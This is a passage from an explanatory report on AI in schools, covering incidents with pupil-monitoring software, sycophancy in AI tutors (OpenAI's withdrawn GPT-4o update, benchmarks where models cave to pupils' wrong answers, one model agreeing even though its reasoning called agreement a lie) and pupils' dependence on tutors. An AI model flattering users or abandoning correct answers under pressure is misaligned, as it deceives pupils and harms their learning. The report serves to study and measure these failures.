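These cases support the argument that schools should also monitor their monitoring software. If an AI system causes an arrest, deletes a pupil's work or exposes a private diary, that is as much an incident as a harmful reply from an AI tutor. The AI Incident Database already lists the Lawrence case. The burden is heavier for pupils who have only a school laptop because, as O'Daffer and colleagues point out, they can't move their private life to another device. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, says companies usually hide how accurate their alerts are, so the public can't weigh these harms against the benefits.

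Districts and companies reply that not monitoring pupils would be worse. Patterson says unmonitored children are on "a digital playground without fences or recess monitors", and argues that a school laptop is the wrong place for unlimited self-exploration because the school is liable if a threat goes unnoticed. A Lawrence board member spoke of a trade "for the greater good". A counsellor in Vancouver welcomes even false alarms because they give her a reason to meet pupils she doesn't know.

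The counsellor is right that false alarms are harmless in her own office, where they lead to a conversation, but they may not be harmless in a school that calls the police. Patterson's point about liability explains why districts buy the software, but it isn't evidence that the software works.

The Lawrence district has also made the legal argument that the software only flagged material and so restricted nobody's speech, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*. Zoe Reiland's experience suggests that it did restrict speech, at least in practice, although a court may need more evidence than that. A judge has allowed the pupils' claims about free speech and unlawful searches to continue against the district, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*.

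### What to tell pupils, keep and share

Only 50% of parents in the 2025 survey knew that their child's school monitored students online, compared with 87% of students. Teachers need to know as well. During Durham's trial of Gaggle, a teacher promised a pupil that an assignment on mental health would be confidential, but the software then alerted school officials to what the pupil had disclosed. According to a classmate, neither the teacher nor the class knew that the school was testing the software.

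Some pupils will avoid the software if schools tell them about the monitoring. But secrecy lasts only until the first alert, and pupils who then feel deceived may also stop confiding in adults. RAND recommends informing pupils and caregivers, explaining how to opt out, and tracking what happens to pupils after an alert, according to K-12 Dive's summary. Opting out has to be a real choice, but Owasso refused to let Zoe bring her own laptop when her father asked.

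Keeping less data would limit the damage from the next leak. As soon as staff judge an alert to be a non-issue, a school could delete the screenshot and keep only the date, category and decision. At Lawrence's rate of non-issues, this would remove almost two-thirds of the stored screenshots, and the school could still calculate precision. Real cases need a longer record, but only the people helping the child need to read it.

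Schools can also collect less data. After leaving Gaggle, the Lawrence district told its board that it had limited the replacement, ManagedMethods, to scanning pupils' Google files and email for self-harm, violence and indecent images, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*. O'Daffer and colleagues suggest that monitoring outside school hours should require families to opt in. This would protect pupils' privacy in the evenings, but it would also miss evening messages to an AI tutor, which may be the ones that matter most. Schools could compromise by monitoring only for explicit signs of immediate danger at night, provided that someone is on duty to respond.

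An alert can identify the danger without repeating everything the child wrote. A safeguarding lead who phones a family about a suicide risk has to explain how urgent it is and what to do that night, but doesn't need to share the diary entry in which the child came out.

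## Sycophancy, from a withdrawn ChatGPT update to tutors that accept wrong answers

None of the alerts described so far would go off if a chatbot told a pupil that a wrong answer was right. The clearest record of how such a fault gets past a company's checks comes from ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model for many users, and withdrew the update within days. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the new replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer account from 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

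### Five days in April 2025

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to a model, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and usage. But some of the expert staff who talk to each model before launch felt its behaviour was slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy.

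No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of that process. OpenAI did already have a policy against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, has a whole section against it. A school that asks a supplier about flattery should therefore ask for test results as well as the policy.

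OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' vague unease and later described this as the wrong call. It doesn't report how often testers had felt the same unease about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders can't tell how reliable a signal it was at the time. The sensible response would have been to run one more test. A few dozen conversations in which the user was plainly wrong might have shown in an afternoon whether the model was sycophantic.

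The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. The first fix came a little over three days after the update reached its first users, and the rollback was complete after about five days.

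That is fairly fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A tutor with 5,000 pupils would collect the same evidence much more slowly. OpenAI had also expected the change to be subtle, so it made no special announcement and put too little in its release notes. A school relying on those notes would not have known there was anything to look for.

### Why a thumbs-up can reward the fault

OpenAI trains a model's behaviour by having it write replies, scoring them with several reward signals and adjusting the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and no experiment separated the effects of the changes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

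A simplified calculation shows how ratings could have this effect. Suppose the total reward gives weight $w_a$ to accuracy and weight $w_u$ to a thumbs-up, and agreeing with a user's mistake raises the chance of a thumbs-up by $d$. Agreement loses $w_a$ and gains $w_u d$, so training favours it when

$$w_u d > w_a$$

If a pupil asks whether 7 × 8 is 54, accuracy has substantial weight in the score, so $d$ would have to be large for the score to favour saying yes. The weight on accuracy, $w_a$, is close to zero when a pupil asks what the tutor thinks of a poem, so almost any weight on ratings favours praise.

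Ratings are a poor way to monitor a tutor, because a pupil who doesn't know the right answer is pleased when the tutor agrees with a wrong one. OpenAI used ratings to help train the model and then, in the A/B test, to help decide whether it was good enough, so the test had the same bias as the training.

Experiments support this explanation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most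 useful advice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions and then repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. Told to put accuracy first, it ended with 81.9% of its answers right. Without special instructions it ended with 59.6%, and told to be strongly sycophantic, with 8.7%. In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy topics with these versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accurate version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect and 0.64 lower for satisfaction, while the strongly sycophantic version's ratings didn't differ significantly from the ordinary one's. A monitor based on ratings would have raised an alarm about the most accurate version and none about the one that abandoned nearly all its correct answers. (The versions also differed in warmth, so people may have disliked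 the accurate one's manner more than its disagreement.)

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to schoolwork. In it, 24 undergraduates repaired faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one of which validated their misconceptions. Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from none. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. A twelve-year-old with only one tutor, and nothing to compare it with, probably wouldn't notice the sycophancy either.

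### How a pupil's guess shifts the answer

*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) measured how much a student's guess changes a model's answer. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and three smaller models from the same families answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each worded in five ways. One version gave no hint. In two others, the student asked "Is it" followed by the right answer or a wrong one. In the last two, the student was torn between two options, either one right and one wrong or both wrong. The models had to reply with a single letter.

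Without a hint from the student, accuracy ranged from 68% for the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, to 84% for the two full-size models. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. On one question, it gave the correct option, B, a probability of 63.7%, but when the student suggested C, it gave C a probability of 98.9%.

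This is the wrong way round for a tutor, because pupils who already know the answer get the most reliable help. Small models are cheap, which attracts suppliers, but they can be much easier to sway. GPT-4o's swing between helpful and harmful hints was about 8 points, against about 30 for GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-4.1 was swayed more than GPT-4o despite coming out nearly a year later, so a newer model can be worse.

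Tutoring involves more than a single letter. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested short dialogues in which the pupil states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the pupil pushes back by misusing advanced jargon, appealing to notes or a teacher, or pleading not to be told they are wrong. The benchmark, EduFrameTrap, covers 360 misconceptions in six subjects, and the main results come from 252 of them.

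GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave in about 14% of the time, but their rates differed by type of pressure. GPT-5.2 gave in to pleading in 18.1% of dialogues, compared with 8.9% for Claude. Claude gave in more often to jargon, in 17.9% of dialogues (30.2% in chemistry), compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.2. The rates for appeals to authority were similar, at 16.8% for GPT-5.2 and 15.3% for Claude. A supplier that tested only one kind of pressure could easily choose the wrong model for its pupils.

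Even the 14% is probably too low by the paper's own standard. The two models that wrote the replies also judged them, and the researchers reviewed all 530 cases where the judges disagreed, labelling 520 as sycophantic. GPT-5.2 had passed all of its own replies, including 322 that ended up labelled sycophantic. It also passed most of Claude's sycophantic replies, so it was probably lenient in general, not just towards itself. The researchers then checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found sycophancy in 10. If that share holds for all the replies that both judges passed, the overall rate is about 23%. The judgements are hard, though, and other teachers might label some replies differently.

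### What only long conversations reveal

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) compared single replies with conversations of five to eight turns in maths, physics and chemistry. It tested ten open-weight models from the Phi, Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Yi families, plus OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The paper defines harm much more broadly than sycophancy. If a pupil asks whether $x = 2$ solves $3x + 5 = 20$, a tutor that says no and supplies the whole solution counts as harmful, because it leaves the pupil nothing to work out.

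The category covering excessive trust in the AI, loss of agency and emotional attachment changed most. Its average harm rate rose from 17.7% in single replies to 77.8% in conversations, and for GPT-5-mini in maths it rose from 14% to 88%. The rate for false or misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%, so a supplier that checked only facts would have seen the tutor improve during the conversation. Even the best models reduced the pupil's misconception only about a quarter of the time.

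The comparison exaggerates the effect of length, because the researchers wrote the longer conversations to escalate towards a particular harm, which pupils don't usually do. Most of the models are also old and small by current standards.

Newer models have the same weakness under sustained pressure. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who holds a false belief, never concedes and makes a new argument every turn. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the falsehood, out of 100 questions, including the 2% to 8% of cases where the model failed to state the correct position at the start.

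| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro first correctly explained that the detection is electromagnetic, but it agreed with the user at turn 12, even though it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed in which the model gave in. A test of a tutor's subject knowledge would therefore miss many of these failures.

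Few pupils will argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, but many would argue for five if they thought it might get their homework marked correct, and the rates at five turns are already high.

Some newer models do much better on simpler tests. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models in about 760,000 controlled replays. When a fairly confident user disagreed with a moral judgement, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without the disagreement, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 26 points more often. Claude Opus 5 showed no such increase. On arithmetic, Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted by at least 68 points, while GPT-5-mini barely changed. Anthropic's own audit suggests a small further improvement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averages 1.60 on the audit's ten-point scale, where lower is better,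 and that Opus 5 averaged 1.77. Because that audit looks for unprompted praise, agreement and apology, it gives little indication of whether a tutor would accept 54 as the product of 7 and 8, so a supplier has to test its own product on its own subject.

### Flip rate and confirmation rate

Two indicators would let a supplier track this after release. The flip rate comes from planted questions, which the supplier writes and sends to the tutor itself. It is the share of questions answered correctly alone that turn wrong after a pupil suggests a wrong answer. If the tutor gets $n$ questions right when asked without a hint, and $k$ of those wrong when asked in a fresh conversation with a wrong suggestion, then

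$$F = \frac{k}{n}$$

The confirmation rate comes from live logs. It is the share of pupils' wrong answers that the tutor accepts, either by saying they are right or by moving on as though they were. If pupils give $W$ wrong answers and the tutor accepts $A$ of them,

$$C = \frac{A}{W}$$

Calculating it requires an answer key to identify which answers belong in $W$. The measure detects the yea-sayer effect, which Rori's filter could not detect, at least for questions with a right answer.

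The flip rate is more informative than a fall in accuracy. Let $a$ be accuracy without a hint, $a_w$ accuracy after a wrong suggestion, and $G$ the share of questions the model gets wrong alone but right after the suggestion. Then

$$a_w = a(1-F) + (1-a)G, \quad \text{so} \quad F \geq \frac{a - a_w}{a}$$

GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell 15 points, from 68% to 53%, so at least 22% of its correct answers must have become wrong. The share would be higher if any of its wrong answers became right.

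Some answers change even without a suggestion from the pupil, so Huang and Zhang replay every conversation without the user's objection and subtract the changes that still occur. They also distinguish giving in from correcting a mistake. When challenged on arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated and gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work. Counting every changed answer would treat corrections as sycophancy, so the flip rate counts only changes from right to wrong.

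Planted questions stay the same, so a jump in the flip rate points to a change in the model or the supplier's instructions, and the supplier can check it before any pupil logs on. But the mistakes in these questions come from invented pupils and may differ from those real pupils make. The confirmation rate covers real mistakes, but it can also rise because the class has moved from times tables to probability, where errors are harder to spot. Comparing the same exercises before and after an update reduces this problem.

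### When flips rise from 9 to 27

Suppose a supplier has 180 planted questions that its tutor answers correctly without a suggestion, both before and after a model update. When a wrong answer is suggested, the tutor abandons its correct answer on 9 questions before the update and 27 after it, so the flip rate rises from 5% to 15%. Could this rise be due to chance?

A quick calculation treats the two runs as separate samples of 180 questions. The pooled rate is 10%, and the difference divided by its standard error is

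$$z = \frac{0.15 - 0.05}{\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90 \times \left(\frac{1}{180} + \frac{1}{180}\right)}} \approx 3.16$$

If the update had made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur about once in 640 tries.

But these are the same 180 questions, and a question that was easy to flip last week probably still is. The runs aren't independent, so the supplier needs a paired test. McNemar's test uses only the questions whose result changed. Let $b$ be the number that flip only after the update and $c$ the number that flip only before it. If the update made no difference, each changed question is as likely to be in one group as the other, like a coin toss. When $b$ is larger than $c$, the chance of a split at least this uneven is

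$$P = 2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

The totals of 9 and 27 don't determine $b$ and $c$, so the supplier has to keep the result for each question.

| Flip in both runs | Only before ($c$) | Only after ($b$) | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 18 | 1 in 131,000 |
| 6 | 3 | 21 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 0 | 9 | 27 | 1 in 250 |

Even with no overlap, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the evidence is weaker if 40 of the questions are versions of the same mistake about fractions. The supplier should also run the old version twice to see how much its answers vary between runs.

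Smaller changes are harder to detect. If flips rose from 9 to 13, with 3 questions flipping only before and 7 only after, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A supplier that tests weekly through a 40-week school year, and investigates every result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, should expect about two a year. To reduce them, it could lower the threshold to 0.5% or repeat the test with new questions before acting.

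The check takes 360 messages per run, uses no pupil data and needs no teacher if the answers are numbers or letters. A supplier could run it every night and see a jump like this by the next morning. The supplier should keep some questions secret and replace them occasionally, so that its engineers don't end up tuning the tutor to the test. It should also include some conversations of five or ten turns, because a single suggestion can't reveal the failures that Tang and colleagues found.

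This might not have caught the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's accounts describe flattery and emotional validation, and a model can flatter people without changing its answers to factual questions. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the ordinary and strongly sycophantic versions differed enormously in how often they abandoned correct answers, but they were about equally swayed when users said they liked a piece of work, so praise needs a separate test.

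### Encouragement and essays

Good teachers encourage pupils who are wrong, so the tone of a reply is a bad guide to sycophancy. Suppose a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. One tutor replies that looking for a way to combine the fractions was a good idea, and asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. This reply is warm, and it leads the pupil to see that the answer is smaller than one of the fractions they added. Another tutor replies that this is a creative approach and offers the next question. The second reply contains no false statement, but the pupil will still believe the answer is 2/5.

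A scorer should therefore judge each reply by what the pupil could reasonably believe afterwards, and count the first as a correction and the second as a confirmation. This distinction also matters for rules such as England's ban on flattery, which would do harm if suppliers responded by making their tutors cold. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that blunt correction can discourage some learners. They ask for replies that are "kind-but-correct", and count a reply as sycophantic only if it validates or substantially blurs a misconception after the pupil has pressed for agreement.

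They also accept that deferring to a teacher can be right. If a physics class uses 10 m/s² for gravity, a tutor that insists on 9.8 is unhelpful. The answer key should record such conventions, or the supplier will count following them as a fault.

Essays have no answer key, but a supplier can still test for flattery by submitting the same essay twice, once with a remark such as "I really like this" and once without. The assessment should be the same both times. Naveed and Fain ran this test on arguments, poems and mathematical work. Excluding ties, the ordinary version of the model gave more positive feedback after the remark in 94.7% of comparisons, where about 50% would mean the remark had no effect. The version told to put accuracy first did so in 65.2%, so it was less biased but still not neutral.

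A school could run this test itself with 20 old essays and a teacher who doesn't know which feedback came with the remark. If the teacher finds the feedback warmer with the remark in 16 of the 20 pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 85 tries. The test shows whether the tutor flatters, but not whether its criticism is any good, so a tutor that calls every essay mediocre would pass.

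### A pupil who is right against the key

Arvin cites an estimate that about 6.5% of the answers in the key to the question set used in *Check My Work?* are wrong. This can badly distort the confirmation rate, because when the key is wrong, a pupil who answers correctly counts as wrong, and a tutor that agrees with the pupil counts as sycophantic.

Suppose pupils give 1,000 answers, 700 of them right, and the tutor accepts 3% of the 300 wrong ones, which is 9. Suppose also that the answer key is wrong for 20 of the 1,000 answers, 14 of which were right. The key then marks up to 314 answers as wrong, and the tutor accepts 23 of them, 9 that are wrong and 14 that are right. With 314 marked wrong, the measured confirmation rate is 7.3%, more than double the true rate. To correct the rate and find mistakes in the key, the supplier needs a teacher to read only those 23 answers.

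A correct answer key can still be too narrow to cover every valid method. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), physics students complained that the feedback adapted poorly when they used a valid method outside the system's scheme. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and reports 137 faulty responses to wrong answers and 30 to correct ones. Some of the faults occurred because the AI had difficulty accepting a correct answer.

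A supplier that tries only to lower its confirmation rate could make this worse. A tutor that rejected every answer would have a confirmation rate of zero but be useless. The planted questions should therefore also include correct answers, some reached by unusual methods, and the supplier should count how many the tutor wrongly disputes.

Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, tried a small version of this with free ChatGPT in July 2026, using one correct organic-chemistry lab result and five altered copies, each with a deliberate error. Asked neutrally, ChatGPT found three of the five errors. It found the other two only after the user wrote that a teaching assistant had seen something wrong, without saying what. In one of those two cases, it recognised the error but kept a wrong conclusion that depended on it. It also raised speculative concerns about the correct result, though it kept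 the right calculation. Six conversations are too few to estimate a rate, but a chemistry teacher could repeat the test in a free period.

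## Dependence on the tutor, from a Turkish maths trial to patterns in chat logs

Pupils who let a tutor do their thinking can end up knowing less, even if the tutor never accepts a wrong answer. Their logs look much like those of pupils who work hard with the tutor's help, because both groups log in often, finish their exercises and get good marks. Other pupils with similar logs may mostly want the tutor's company.

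The difference shows when the AI is taken away. A pupil who let the tutor do her thinking does worse on a paper test than if she had never used it. A pupil who used it heavily but productively does as well or better. An emotionally dependent pupil may do fine on the test but miss the chatbot, and may have stopped telling people the things she tells it.

### A trial in fifty Turkish classrooms

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the study, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, in 2025. An earlier preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

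About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions each, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher went over a topic on the board, then the pupils practised on exercises and sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely matched one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

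The classes differed only in what students could use during the practice period. The control classes had their books and notes. A second group had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that gave GPT-4 the problem and an instruction to help. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but also gave it the correct solution, a teacher-written list of common mistakes, and an instruction to offer hints but never the full answer.

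| Arm | Practice score | Exam score | Exam compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% | |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% | 5.4 points lower |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% | 0.4 points lower |

Each AI arm's score is the control average plus the tutor's estimated effect, adjusted for earlier grades, teachers and graders. Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than in the control group, which had no AI. On the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17% lower than the control group.

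The 17% figure depends somewhat on the adjustments. The simpler, preregistered comparison gives a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11%. The result for GPT Tutor doesn't rule out harm, because its margin of error runs from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%. The guardrails clearly removed most of the harm, but even with the answer key and hints written by teachers, the tutor didn't produce better results than a textbook.

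### Why the practice marks hid the loss

The practice marks accurately measured what pupils could do with GPT-4's help. A teacher who saw only those marks would have concluded that both tutors worked and that GPT Base was far better than a book.

Asking the pupils would not have revealed the harm. After each exam, the researchers asked them how much they had learned and how well they had done. GPT Base pupils didn't think they had learned less or performed worse than the control group. GPT Tutor pupils thought they had done better on the exam than the control group, but they hadn't. Both groups said they would give up several minutes of exam time to have the AI back.

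There are two obvious explanations for the lower exam scores. GPT Base may have taught pupils wrong methods, since it answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, or pupils may have copied its answers without thinking. Bastani and colleagues could test the first explanation because each exam problem had a matching practice problem. If pupils had learned wrong methods, they should have done especially badly on exam problems whose matching practice problems GPT Base tended to get wrong through faulty logic. The researchers found no evidence of that, although those errors did lower the practice scores.

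The messages also suggest that pupils were copying. In the fourth session, 36% of pupils' opening messages to GPT Base asked for the answer, and another 26% just repeated the question. By then, pupils using GPT Tutor most often opened with an attempted answer.

GPT-4's errors lowered the practice marks of pupils who copied from it. A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, so pupils who copied would have close to perfect practice marks, which would show even less about what they had learned.

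An alert for heavy use would also have misled the school. Pupils sent more messages per problem to GPT Tutor than to GPT Base and spent 13% longer with it, so the alert would have flagged the safer product.

### The gap between assisted and unaided scores

A school can't run a randomised trial each term, but it can compare what pupils score with the AI and without it. Let $A$ be the assisted score and $U$ the unaided score on equally hard problems about the same material. The assisted–unaided gap is

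$$G = A - U$$

In the Turkish trial, the gap was about 15 points for GPT Base, −4 points for the control group and 33 points for GPT Tutor, which did little or no harm. A school that ranked the two products by the size of the gap would have rejected GPT Tutor, the better one.

A wide gap shows that practice marks no longer tell the teacher what a pupil can do alone. Whether the pupil has lost anything is a separate matter, and it depends on how the gap came to widen:

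$$\Delta G = \Delta A - \Delta U$$

If $A$ rises while $U$ stays level, the tutor is helping with the exercises and teaching about as much as before. If $U$ falls, something is wrong. If $U$ rises more slowly than $A$, the gap between them widens even though the pupil is learning. Suppliers that must report on offloading under England's standards should therefore report both scores, not just the difference.

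A falling $U$ still needs a comparison, because the second quiz may have been harder. The class average helps, unless the whole class uses the same tutor and is declining together. In that case the school needs to compare with a parallel class that doesn't use the tutor, or reuse a few questions from previous years.

The unaided part also needs supervision. The Turkish pupils could not open other sites during the sessions, but pupils at home can. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Relying on LLMs* that students often get around ChatGPT's Study mode by switching back to the standard mode. If a supplier turned off its tutor for one exercise in ten, it would probably measure how well pupils do with another chatbot's help.

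### Fast homework in America and China

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) show how much supervision matters. They used ten years of logs from ALEKS, an American maths platform that never added AI tutoring to the parts they studied. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems that require moving things on the screen.

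Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high-school students spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems. It fell by 27% among college students and 9% among middle-school students, with no detectable change in Grade 5. In a separate college placement test, response times on the two kinds of problem also diverged, but only when the test was unsupervised.

The team then found that students' odds of answering word problems correctly, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. If 60% of students used to get a question right, about 53% would now do so under supervision and 74% without it. So a supposedly unaided quiz taken at home may show improvement while students' knowledge is declining.

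The evidence on retention is limited because it comes from 6,698 supervised answers, not the headline 3.2 million interactions. The margin of error for the fall in the odds runs from 2% to 44%. The researchers never observed anyone using AI, and the students in the tests weren't the same group as those in the learning logs. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, though it's hard to see how the company gains from this result.

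*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports a much larger loss. The researchers followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county for up to 30 months, during which most of the pupils began using AI. Within about six months after pupils started, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had dropped from 64 to 45 minutes, but their monthly closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20%. The full loss took about two years to show in entrance-exam scores, reaching 18% for college entrance and 24% for high-school entrance.

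These pupils chose for themselves whether to use AI, so some may have started because they were already losing interest in school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that users and non-users had nearly identical scores before adoption, and that falls this large almost never happened to pupils without AI. That is a good reply, but the size of the effect still calls for some caution, because the homework time saved was only 5% or 6% of the pupils' weekly study time. The researchers suspect that the same pupils also outsourced other schoolwork, but their data can't confirm this.

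Homework time was a useful signal. Pupils who didn't use AI rarely finished an assignment in under 50 minutes. After more than five months of use, 81% of AI users finished that quickly, and they had high homework marks but very low exam marks. AI users who took between 50 and 65 minutes had exam scores similar to those of non-users. The school's platform records the time the same week, long before exams show the full damage. The Decoder's *A 26000 student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that the researchers suggest tracking completion time instead of homework grades.

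Completion time would work as a signal only until pupils found out it was being monitored. The platform measures the interval between opening an assignment and submitting it, so pupils could record a normal time by leaving the page open. Making pupils take longer also wouldn't necessarily restore their learning, since pupils who work slowly may differ in other ways, such as having a parent in the room.

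Teachers had trouble seeing the decline because each usually taught a pupil only one subject. Among pupils who don't use AI, a fall of this size in a single subject shows up in about 4% of monthly records, or about two pupils in a class of 55. Only five non-users in the whole sample had a comparable fall in their average across all subjects. A school could combine its records from all subjects in one spreadsheet at almost no cost, and would find these pupils much sooner than any one teacher could.

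### Trials in which students learned more

Some experiments, however, found that students learned more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and they still had an advantage a week later. In an earlier trial, fewer than 200 Harvard students used an AI physics tutor in their dorms and learned more than twice as much as in their usual class, in less time, according to KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time*.

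Age or ability may explain part of the difference, but the students in the essay trial also used the time they saved differently. Contractor and Reyes found that they spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. They were supervised and had little to gain by finishing early, whereas a fifteen-year-old using the same tool at home can stop when the homework is done. This fits the Chinese finding that AI users with normal homework times did about as well as everyone else, and it suggests that the harm comes mostly from work the pupil no longer does.

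Other recent evidence is mixed. Rismanchian and colleagues cite three experiments from 2026 in which AI help improved maths and reading but reduced persistence and performance on later unaided tasks. *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati, 2026) followed 68 undergraduates who reported how they used AI for weekly assignments. Those who used it for more than half of the assignments scored lower on three unaided midterms, although the gap between users and non-users narrowed over the term. The sample was small, and because students were not randomly assigned to use AI, the lower scores may reflect weaker students using it more.

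Most studies of AI tutoring don't measure learning. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, coded 88 studies and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching but only 34 measured any later result for the learner or the task. They cite a five-month trial in high schools, in which students whose tutor adapted the order of exercises did better on an unaided final exam than students whose tutor used a fixed order. That is encouraging for adaptive practice, but it doesn't show whether either version was better than having no tutor.

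### From gaming detectors to reliance detectors

Exams taken without the tutor come late, so researchers have tried to detect dependence from logs, starting long before chatbots. Older maths tutoring software gave hints in steps, and the last step usually contained the answer. Some pupils clicked straight through to it or guessed rapidly until the software accepted an answer. In 2004, Ryan Baker and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University called this "gaming the system" and built a detector for it, using classroom observations and logged actions such as bursts of very fast answers. Pupils who did this a lot tended to do worse on a later test.

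A chatbot has no hint button whose clicks can be counted, so a detector has to infer from free text whether a pupil wants an explanation or an answer and, if possible, what the pupil did with the reply. Three studies from 2026 attempt this, all with students or adults older than most pupils.

In *RelianceScope*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) logged 79 college students building a web application with a chatbot's help. They classified each exchange by how the student asked for help and how the student used the response. Either could be passive, active or constructive, which gives nine patterns. For example, a student who pastes in the task and copies out the code is passive in both, while one who asks for an example instead of the answer and then writes the code alone is constructive in both. The most reliant pattern accounted for 44% of exchanges.

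The team labelled the exchanges by hand and tested whether a language model could reproduce the labels. The model reached an F1 score of 0.81 for passive help-seeking and 0.76 for passive use of the response. These scores overstate how well it did, because passive behaviour was so common. If at least 44% of exchanges are passive, a program that labelled every exchange passive would score at least 0.61.

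For *TutorTrace*, Barron, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected about 180,000 keystrokes, pastes, test runs and other events from 480 students in introductory Python courses. Their software groups these events into stretches of behaviour such as writing code, debugging, thinking or idling. Its labels matched experts' labels 87% of the time and students' own accounts 78% of the time, though this check covered only six sessions.

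They also tried to predict whether a student's next question would be guided or dependent, and achieved an AUROC of 0.717. Given one randomly chosen question of each kind, the software ranks the pair correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is accurate enough to adjust a tutor's next hint, but not to flag a pupil to a teacher.

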